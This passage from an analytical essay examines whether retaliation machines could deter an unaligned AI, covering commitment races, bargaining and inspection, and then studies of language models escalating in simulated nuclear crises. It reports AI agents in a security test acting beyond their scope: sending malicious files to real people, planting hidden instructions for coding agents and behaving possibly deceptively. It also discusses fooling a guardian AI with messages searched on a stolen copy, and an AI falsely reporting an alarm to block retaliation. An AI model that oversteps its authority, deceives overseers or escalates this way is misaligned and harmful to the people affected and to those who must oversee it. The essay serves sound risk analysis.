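Decision theorists disagree about whether such a policy is rational. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Once humans have built a retaliation machine, ignoring it can't remove it, so the agent should compare its expected loss with its gain and perhaps give in.

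Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. If humans decide whether to build the machine by predicting how the AI will respond, an AI with a policy of ignoring the machine gives them a reason not to build it. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, rejects it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but an AI might follow it anyway. Gauthier, working from different premises, also allowed that the rational response to a threatener might be a policy of resistance, and that threats might be irrational among fully rational people.

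People who recommend ignoring threats usually make an exception for things the other side would do anyway. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, and a borrower who ignores its warnings will lose the house. The advice applies to threats to do something that hurts the threatener too and has no purpose except to change someone's behaviour.

If an unaligned AI distinguished defense from extortion, it would take seriously a threat of retaliation that protected survivors, because humans would have their own reasons to carry it out. It would ignore a threat of pointless destruction. An irrevocable machine might therefore add least to deterrence in the case it was built for, where humans would have no reason of their own to retaliate. This is an inference, and the distinction may not be clear in practice. Humans might regard their retaliatory reserve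 as purely defensive, while an AI that thought it had a right to expand might regard it as extortion.

### Racing to commit first

A policy of ignoring threats is also a commitment, so its effect depends on which side learns of the other's commitment first. In the table, as before, the AI gains 100 from attacking and loses 150 if retaliation follows. Humans lose 100 from an attack and another 30 if they retaliate.

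| | AI gives in to threats | AI ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| Humans build the machine | No attack: humans 0, AI 0 | Attack and retaliation: humans −130, AI −50 |
| Humans do not build it | Attack: humans −100, AI +100 | Attack: humans −100, AI +100 |

Each side gains by committing first. If the AI has not yet settled on a policy when it learns that the retaliation machine exists, it does best to give in. Humans do best not to build the machine if they first learn that the AI ignores threats, even though they expect an attack. If both sides commit without knowing about the other's commitment, both get their worst result.

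Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect them to work and give in to credible threats. He compares them to drivers in a game of Chicken, where the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. The order that matters is the one in which the agents learn about each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which the commitments are made.

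Agents are under pressure to commit early, before they have thought things through. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs each alter themselves to punish bullies severely, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair division and so disagree about what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks AGI could make such commitments more easily than people can, because an AI can bind itself by changing its code and may find it easier to convince others that it has. He is not certain that this is a big problem.

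To win the race to commit first, humans would have to build the reserve's retaliation machine before anyone knew how often its sensors gave false alarms or what the AI valued. Christiano counted such commitments among the reckless strategies that cautious agents have to avoid, which suggests humans would often lose the race.

One remedy is to make commitments conditional, so that each side's retaliation depends on what the other has done. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this avoids the crudest mistakes, such as failing to plan for a basic contingency. But each agent still has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's, and their demands can clash. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, though not for the reasons people usually give.

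The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* was more optimistic. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. Another suggestion is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This would require an unaligned AI to observe the delay.

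### Bargaining instead of fighting

Since war destroys things both sides want, they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this standard model of war to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of it, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability p, war is worth

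p × (1 − d) to the AI, and (1 − p) × (1 − d) to humans

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4.

The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its own chance at 0.8 and humans put it at 0.5. The AI will demand at least 0.64 of the pot and humans at least 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely here. Tests of AI ability do not translate into chances of victory, no war of this kind has happened before, and people may not accept that an AI is an opponent they have to bargain with.

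A retaliation machine would help by raising d if both sides believed in it. At d = 0.4, the same overconfident AI would demand 0.48 and humans would demand 0.3, leaving room for a deal. A secret machine would not lower the AI's demand. Goldstein warns that uncertainty about AI capabilities makes bluffing by either side more dangerous than usual.

A second obstacle in Goldstein's model is that humans can't rely on a promise from an AI that is gaining strength, which again gives both sides a reason to strike first. He treats an off-switch as a case of the same problem, because accepting one makes the AI weaker.

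In principle, a retaliation system that nobody can alter could enforce a deal after humans had become too weak to enforce it themselves. But its builders couldn't update it, while an AI that kept improving could study it year after year. The deterrent would probably fail without its builders noticing.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited once it started. Human enemies have relied on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the difference between nuclear and other weapons, that both could recognise without talking. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to match those of its opponent. In his illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. A side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the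 other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Once a machine set to retaliate with everything began to do so, that chance would be zero.

### Proving the commitment without exposing the reserve

All this assumes that the AI knows what the machine will do. Unlike a person's intentions, a program can be published for others to read. DiGiovanni points out that AIs could cooperate by making their decisions depend on each other's source code, without needing an unusual decision theory. A reserve could similarly publish its rule for retaliating and invite inspection.

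Disclosing the program's code would reveal how to get around its retaliation rule. If the program retaliated only after two sites went silent and a day passed without contact, an attacker would silence one site and forge the contact. Disclosing a trained model's weights would reveal less, because its behaviour can't simply be read from them, but for the same reason an inspector could not confirm that it would retaliate.

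A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It might show that a secret program contains no command to cancel. It would not show that the reserve runs that program, or that nobody has a hidden switch for the power supply. Some chips can sign a report of the software they are running, but the AI would have to trust the humans who made the chips.

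The builders could also open a sample of sites. Suppose they publish a separately encrypted record of each of the reserve's twenty sites. The AI picks any three, and the builders give it the keys to those records so that it can check that the sites are real. If ten of the twenty were fakes, the chance that all three picks would be genuine is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.11

so the AI would catch the bluff about 89% of the time. Revealing three sites leaves seventeen hidden, and in the earlier example this lowers the chance that at least one survives from 0.88 to 0.83. The greater cost is that the AI would get to examine three working sites. If the others had the same design, it might find a flaw that disabled all of them. It would be safer to open sites that had nothing in common with the rest except the rule for retaliating, though that would prove less about the rest.

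None of these methods works on an AI that is still hiding, because it can't ask for an inspection without revealing itself. It could still read whatever the builders had made public.

### Weaker commitments

A commitment does not have to be absolute to deter. With G = 100 and D = 150, q has to exceed 0.67, so a reserve with a 0.9 chance of surviving leaves a small margin. Its owner could make retaliation slightly less certain in exchange for safety.

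One way is to have the machine retaliate with a stated probability, a mechanical version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. If that probability is 0.75, q is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is just enough. This also prevents a quarter of the retaliations that false alarms would have caused. The machine has to make the random choice itself, because people who drew "retaliate" would have the same reasons as before to back out.

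A much larger threat needs a much smaller probability of retaliation, but this does not reduce the expected harm from a false alarm if the harm to people grows in proportion to the threat. With D = 1,500, an 8% chance of retaliating is enough. If the harm to people rises from 30 to 300, a false alarm causes an expected harm of 0.08 × 300 = 24, compared with 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 for the smaller threat. Randomising therefore gains little when the reserve can choose a smaller target, and is more useful when the only retaliation available is enormous.

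A commitment could also lapse after a set period, such as thirty days, unless people renewed it. They could then correct an error in the machine or an obsolete rule within a month. However, a false alarm during those thirty days would be just as dangerous.

An AI could also wait for a commitment to lapse before attacking. If people fail to renew on time in 5% of months, the chance of at least one gap in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The AI could instead attack on the last day of a term, when the commitment would expire before the machine had time to retaliate. The builders would have to renew the commitment well before it ran out, which would make gaps rarer but lengthen the time during which nobody could correct a mistake.

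Giving several people the power to cancel retaliation protects better against false alarms than giving one person that power. Suppose each person wrongly cancels a justified retaliation 10% of the time, and recognises a false alarm and cancels in time 80% of the time. The table also assumes that they decide independently and that the reserve survives with probability 0.9.

| Who can cancel | Justified retaliation goes ahead | q | Mistaken retaliation goes ahead |
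|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| One person | 90% | 0.81 | 20% |
| Any one of three | 73% | 0.66 | 0.8% |
| Any one of five | 59% | 0.53 | 0.03% |
| Any two of five, together | 92% | 0.83 | 0.7% |

Letting any one of three people cancel the retaliation brings q just below the threshold. Requiring two out of five does better on both counts. An attacker then has to capture or persuade two people instead of one. Both arrangements need time for people to investigate, so they suit hidden sites that can wait but are useless for a machine that must act within a second. A network failure that cut off all five people at once would remove the protection.

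The 10% figure is the most doubtful. It is plausible if retaliation would stop further attacks, which would give people a reason to let it go ahead. If they thought retaliation was pointless, each might cancel it half the time. Under the two-out-of-five rule, only 19% of justified retaliations would then go ahead, and q would be 0.17. A reserve can therefore let people cancel if its retaliation would help the survivors, but a threat of pointless destruction would lose nearly all its deterrent effect if people could cancel it.

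## Letting an aligned AI decide instead of a fixed rule

People need time to investigate before they can cancel a mistaken retaliation, and a fast attack may not leave them any. A dead hand can act in time, but it can't distinguish a power failure from an attack unless its builders planned for that case. An aligned AI might do better than either because it could examine all the evidence and still decide within seconds.

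The table compares the three. Its entries are inferences, and the times are rough guesses.

| | Person or committee | Fixed rule, such as a dead hand | AI that weighs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes to days | Milliseconds | Seconds |
| Evidence nobody planned for | Can use it | Ignores it | Can use it |
| Retaliation that would help nobody | May refuse | Carries it out | May refuse |
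| How an attacker could defeat it | Kill, isolate or persuade the people | Learn the rule and get around it | Find inputs that mislead the AI |
| How others can check it beforehand | Ask, and judge the answer | Read the rule | Test the AI |

The argument for letting an aligned AI decide is that it could investigate a warning much faster than a person. A president can check very little in ten minutes, but an AI could read every sensor log, compare the apparent attack with thousands of known faults and contact every site that still responded. Nobody would then have to choose between retaliating too late and retaliating on an unconfirmed warning.

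In the earlier example, launch on warning could matter for attacks lasting between 5 seconds and about two days, because people needed two days to check the evidence and decide. If an AI needed only 20 seconds, the range would shrink to 5 to 25 seconds. Most of the attacks considered so far fall outside that range.

However, some of the time needed for checking is spent waiting for evidence, which faster thinking does not shorten. Tracing the attack on Hugging Face took about a week because two companies each held part of the proof, and faster analysis would not have given either company the other's files. An AI also doesn't help against attacks that finish in less than those five seconds. At an illustrative speed of 100 words a second, a language model needs two and a half seconds to write 250 words of reasoning, about five times as long as the simulated flash worm took to spread.

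For attacks that do leave a few seconds or minutes, the argument still depends on three premises:

- The AI stays aligned during a first strike, a situation it has never met.
- An opponent of similar ability can't deceive it.
- People may rightly hand it the decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has tested an AI that guards a reserve. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders or advisers in imaginary crises.

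*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each of five models played each of three starting situations ten times. All five escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. In one run, GPT-3.5 planned a full nuclear attack on a neighbour because the neighbour had just acquired nuclear weapons.

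These results depend heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. When they added fewer than 50 words instructing it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and its nuclear attacks fell from an already low 0.08 per country to none. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But an attacker who can insert a similarly short instruction may be able to make the model escalate more.

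In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated further by accident, and only the side whose action had escalated knew it was an accident.

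At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for use on a battlefield) in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available kinds of concession or surrender, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game, but with one it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne points out that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. If the deadlines were the cause, that is a problem for a reserve, because its AI would also face a deadline, having to decide before the attack disarmed it.

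Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war, two of them in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In one game, Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which was then escalated to full-scale war under the game's accident rule. An AI that intends to stop just short of disaster can still cause one if its orders pass through unreliable equipment.

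*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, has less alarming results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

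The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be sensible, since real countries have different nuclear policies, and they had no human answers for comparison.

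The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so the launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

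All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's, and launched in at least 93% of runs in Touchent's. Some difference is to be expected, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a multiple-choice question. But the figures differ too widely for any of them to serve as the probability that GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear war.

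The simulations are better evidence about how consistent a model's decisions are. The models' decisions changed with the deadline, the wording, the language and even from one attempt to the next, and a reserve needs an AI that decides consistently despite such changes. None of these studies tested whether a model can tell if an attack is real, which is the main thing a reserve's AI would have to decide. A more relevant experiment would show an AI thousands of sensor records, some from simulated attacks and others from accidents or staged alarms, and count how often it retaliated when there was no attack and how often it failed to respond to one. A model trained for that job might do much better than the general-purpose models in these studies, most of which have since been replaced by later ones.

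### How much testing would be enough

Some of this unsteadiness is fairly easy to reduce. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends retaliation in 2% of runs, at random. If the reserve runs it five times in parallel and acts only when at least three runs agree, the error rate falls to about one in 13,000. A majority vote doesn't correct errors that every run shares, such as a false belief about what an attack looks like.

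Testing can put a limit on those errors, but it takes a great many tests. If an AI makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below

3 / n

with 95% confidence. After 300 perfect trials the rate could still be 1%. To show that it was below one in 10,000, the builders would need 30,000 trials without a single mistake.

That result would apply only to situations like those in the trials, which a real first strike might not resemble. The AI might also behave differently once it realised that the attack was real. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling their models that their actions had real consequences, but nobody can be sure that a model believes such a statement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model would choose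 catastrophic escalation in military use.

A fixed rule also has trouble with unexpected situations, but people can read it and work out what it will do in any situation they can describe. They have to infer what an AI will do from its past behaviour.

### An opponent that studies the AI

Accidents do not look for an AI's weaknesses, but an attacker does. Suppose that only one deceptive message in 10,000 would fool the reserve's AI. If the attacker has a stolen copy and tries 50,000 different messages on it in private, the chance of finding at least one that works is

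1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

An attacker with a copy of the AI could test messages on it until one makes it fail, then send only that message to the real AI. The 30,000 perfect trials would be accurate but almost irrelevant, because they measured how often the AI fails by chance. An attacker can't rehearse on a copy of a human commander. The builders could search for such messages first and retrain the AI to resist them, but they would have to find nearly all of them, because the attacker needs only one that still works.

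An unaligned AI could also use ordinary deception, such as spending years teaching a reserve to expect restraint before attacking. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it did, so Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noticed that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but still predicted only a threat.

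*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that leaders who did not recognise such limits might rely on it too much in a crisis. Such gaps could hurt a reserve even if its AI were better than people on average, because the attacker would target whatever the AI did worst.

An aligned AI is probably easier to talk out of retaliating than into it. It would be open to good evidence that an alarm was false or that the survivors would be safer if it held back, and an attacker could convincingly fake both kinds of evidence.

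### Whether AI agents stay within their authority

An AI could judge an attack correctly and still do more in response than anyone had allowed. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went far outside the test they were supposed to be taking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller cases when it tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents had to break into simulated computer networks, and AISI had deliberately left them with internet access.

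In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. One target, a software maintainer, rejected the code an agent had offered. AISI found no sign that anyone had been harmed, but called this its clearest case of an agent sustaining possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

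The 8% is not a forecast for a reserve, because these agents had orders to attack, which may make overstepping more likely, and one model accounted for most of the incidents. But a reserve would also need an AI that was good at attacking and determined to succeed. If the AI had authority to disconnect one suspect data centre, it might decide that the job required control of the surrounding networks, and the unaligned AI, or another government, could take that for a first strike. The builders would want the AI to stop when told to, but retaliation can't be irrevocable if the AI is corrigible in this way.

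### Giving the AI only a veto

A reserve could use an AI's judgement without letting it start retaliation. A fixed rule would propose retaliating, and the AI could only block the proposal. People could be given the same power to cancel, but the AI could use it within seconds.

The fixed rule in the earlier example retaliated by mistake 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. If the AI blocked 90% of those mistakes, the rate would fall to once every 500 years. If it also blocked 10% of justified retaliations, q would be 0.81, the same as with one person able to cancel. That is still well above the 0.67 needed to deter.

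The improvement is smaller if the same false data fools both the rule and the AI. If that happened in half of the mistaken cases, the AI could block at most half of them, and the rate would be no better than once in 100 years. An aligned AI would also have a motive to misuse the veto if it thought that retaliation would only hurt the survivors. It could then block a justified response by reporting that the alarm was false. As with people who can cancel, this is less of a danger where retaliation would protect the survivors. An attacker would also need to fool only the AI, and only once, to prevent retaliation.

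### Ten seconds to approve

A compromise in which an AI recommends and a person approves could still leave the AI in charge in practice. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to depend on an AI's advice may carry it out with very little thought.

Suppose an officer has ten seconds to confirm each recommendation and approves 98% of them, whether they are right or wrong. The officer then stops 2% of mistaken retaliations and 2% of justified ones. Under the fixed rule above, mistaken retaliations would happen once in 51 years instead of once in 50. The value of the officer's review depends on how much more often the officer refuses bad recommendations than good ones. Here the two rates are equal, whereas in the earlier example a person with time to investigate caught 80% of false alarms and wrongly cancelled only 10% of justified retaliations.

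People can approve too readily even when they have time. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, either by following its bad advice or by missing what it fails to point out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both errors by giving students a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

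A trained officer might be more careful than a student in a laboratory, but the students could see the instruments that proved the computer wrong, while an officer with ten seconds might see only the AI's summary. For AI used close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, records of what the system did, and tests of how people work with it. A reserve's commanders could also include wrong recommendations in drills and count how many the officers caught. If the officers caught almost none, requiring their approval would do little to prevent mistakes.

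The builders must also decide what the AI does if the officer does not answer. An attacker who cuts the officer's line removes the human check if the AI treats silence as approval, and prevents retaliation if the AI waits for an answer.

### Whether people may hand the decision over

The main reason to let an AI decide is that it may decide better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* grants that AI might decide more rationally than people. Anyone who accepts a dead hand has already accepted that no person decides at the last moment. A dead hand commits people to a judgement they made years earlier, while an AI can at least take account of what is happening now.

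But the people who write a fixed rule choose the conditions under which it will retaliate, and can answer for that choice. If they appoint an AI, they choose only who decides, so it might retaliate for a reason that none of them had considered or would have accepted, and it would be hard to say who was responsible for the deaths. This objection is weaker if the AI's judgement is demonstrably better than its makers', just as a patient can be right to trust a surgeon's judgement over their own. No AI has a record of deciding whether to retaliate, though, whereas surgeons have records of past operations.

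The case for letting an aligned AI decide also depends on what it is allowed to do. It is strongest for actions that are urgent and easy to undo, such as disconnecting a data centre for a few days.

### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel have not.

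In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi's statement of 16 November 2024 was narrower, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, an AI could still write the assessment and the list of options, and giving an officer ten seconds to press a button would arguably count as human control.

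*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system, and automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. Other countries could hardly check whether a state was complying, since a command system looks much the same from outside whether or not it includes a person.

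All these promises concern nuclear weapons. A reserve that retaliated by cutting off electricity, shutting down networks or releasing an AI to hunt the attacker would not break them, even if no person took part in the decision. An American defence directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is broader in that it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it is an internal policy that the United States can change, and it exempts cyber operations, which are probably the kind of retaliation an aligned reserve would use most.
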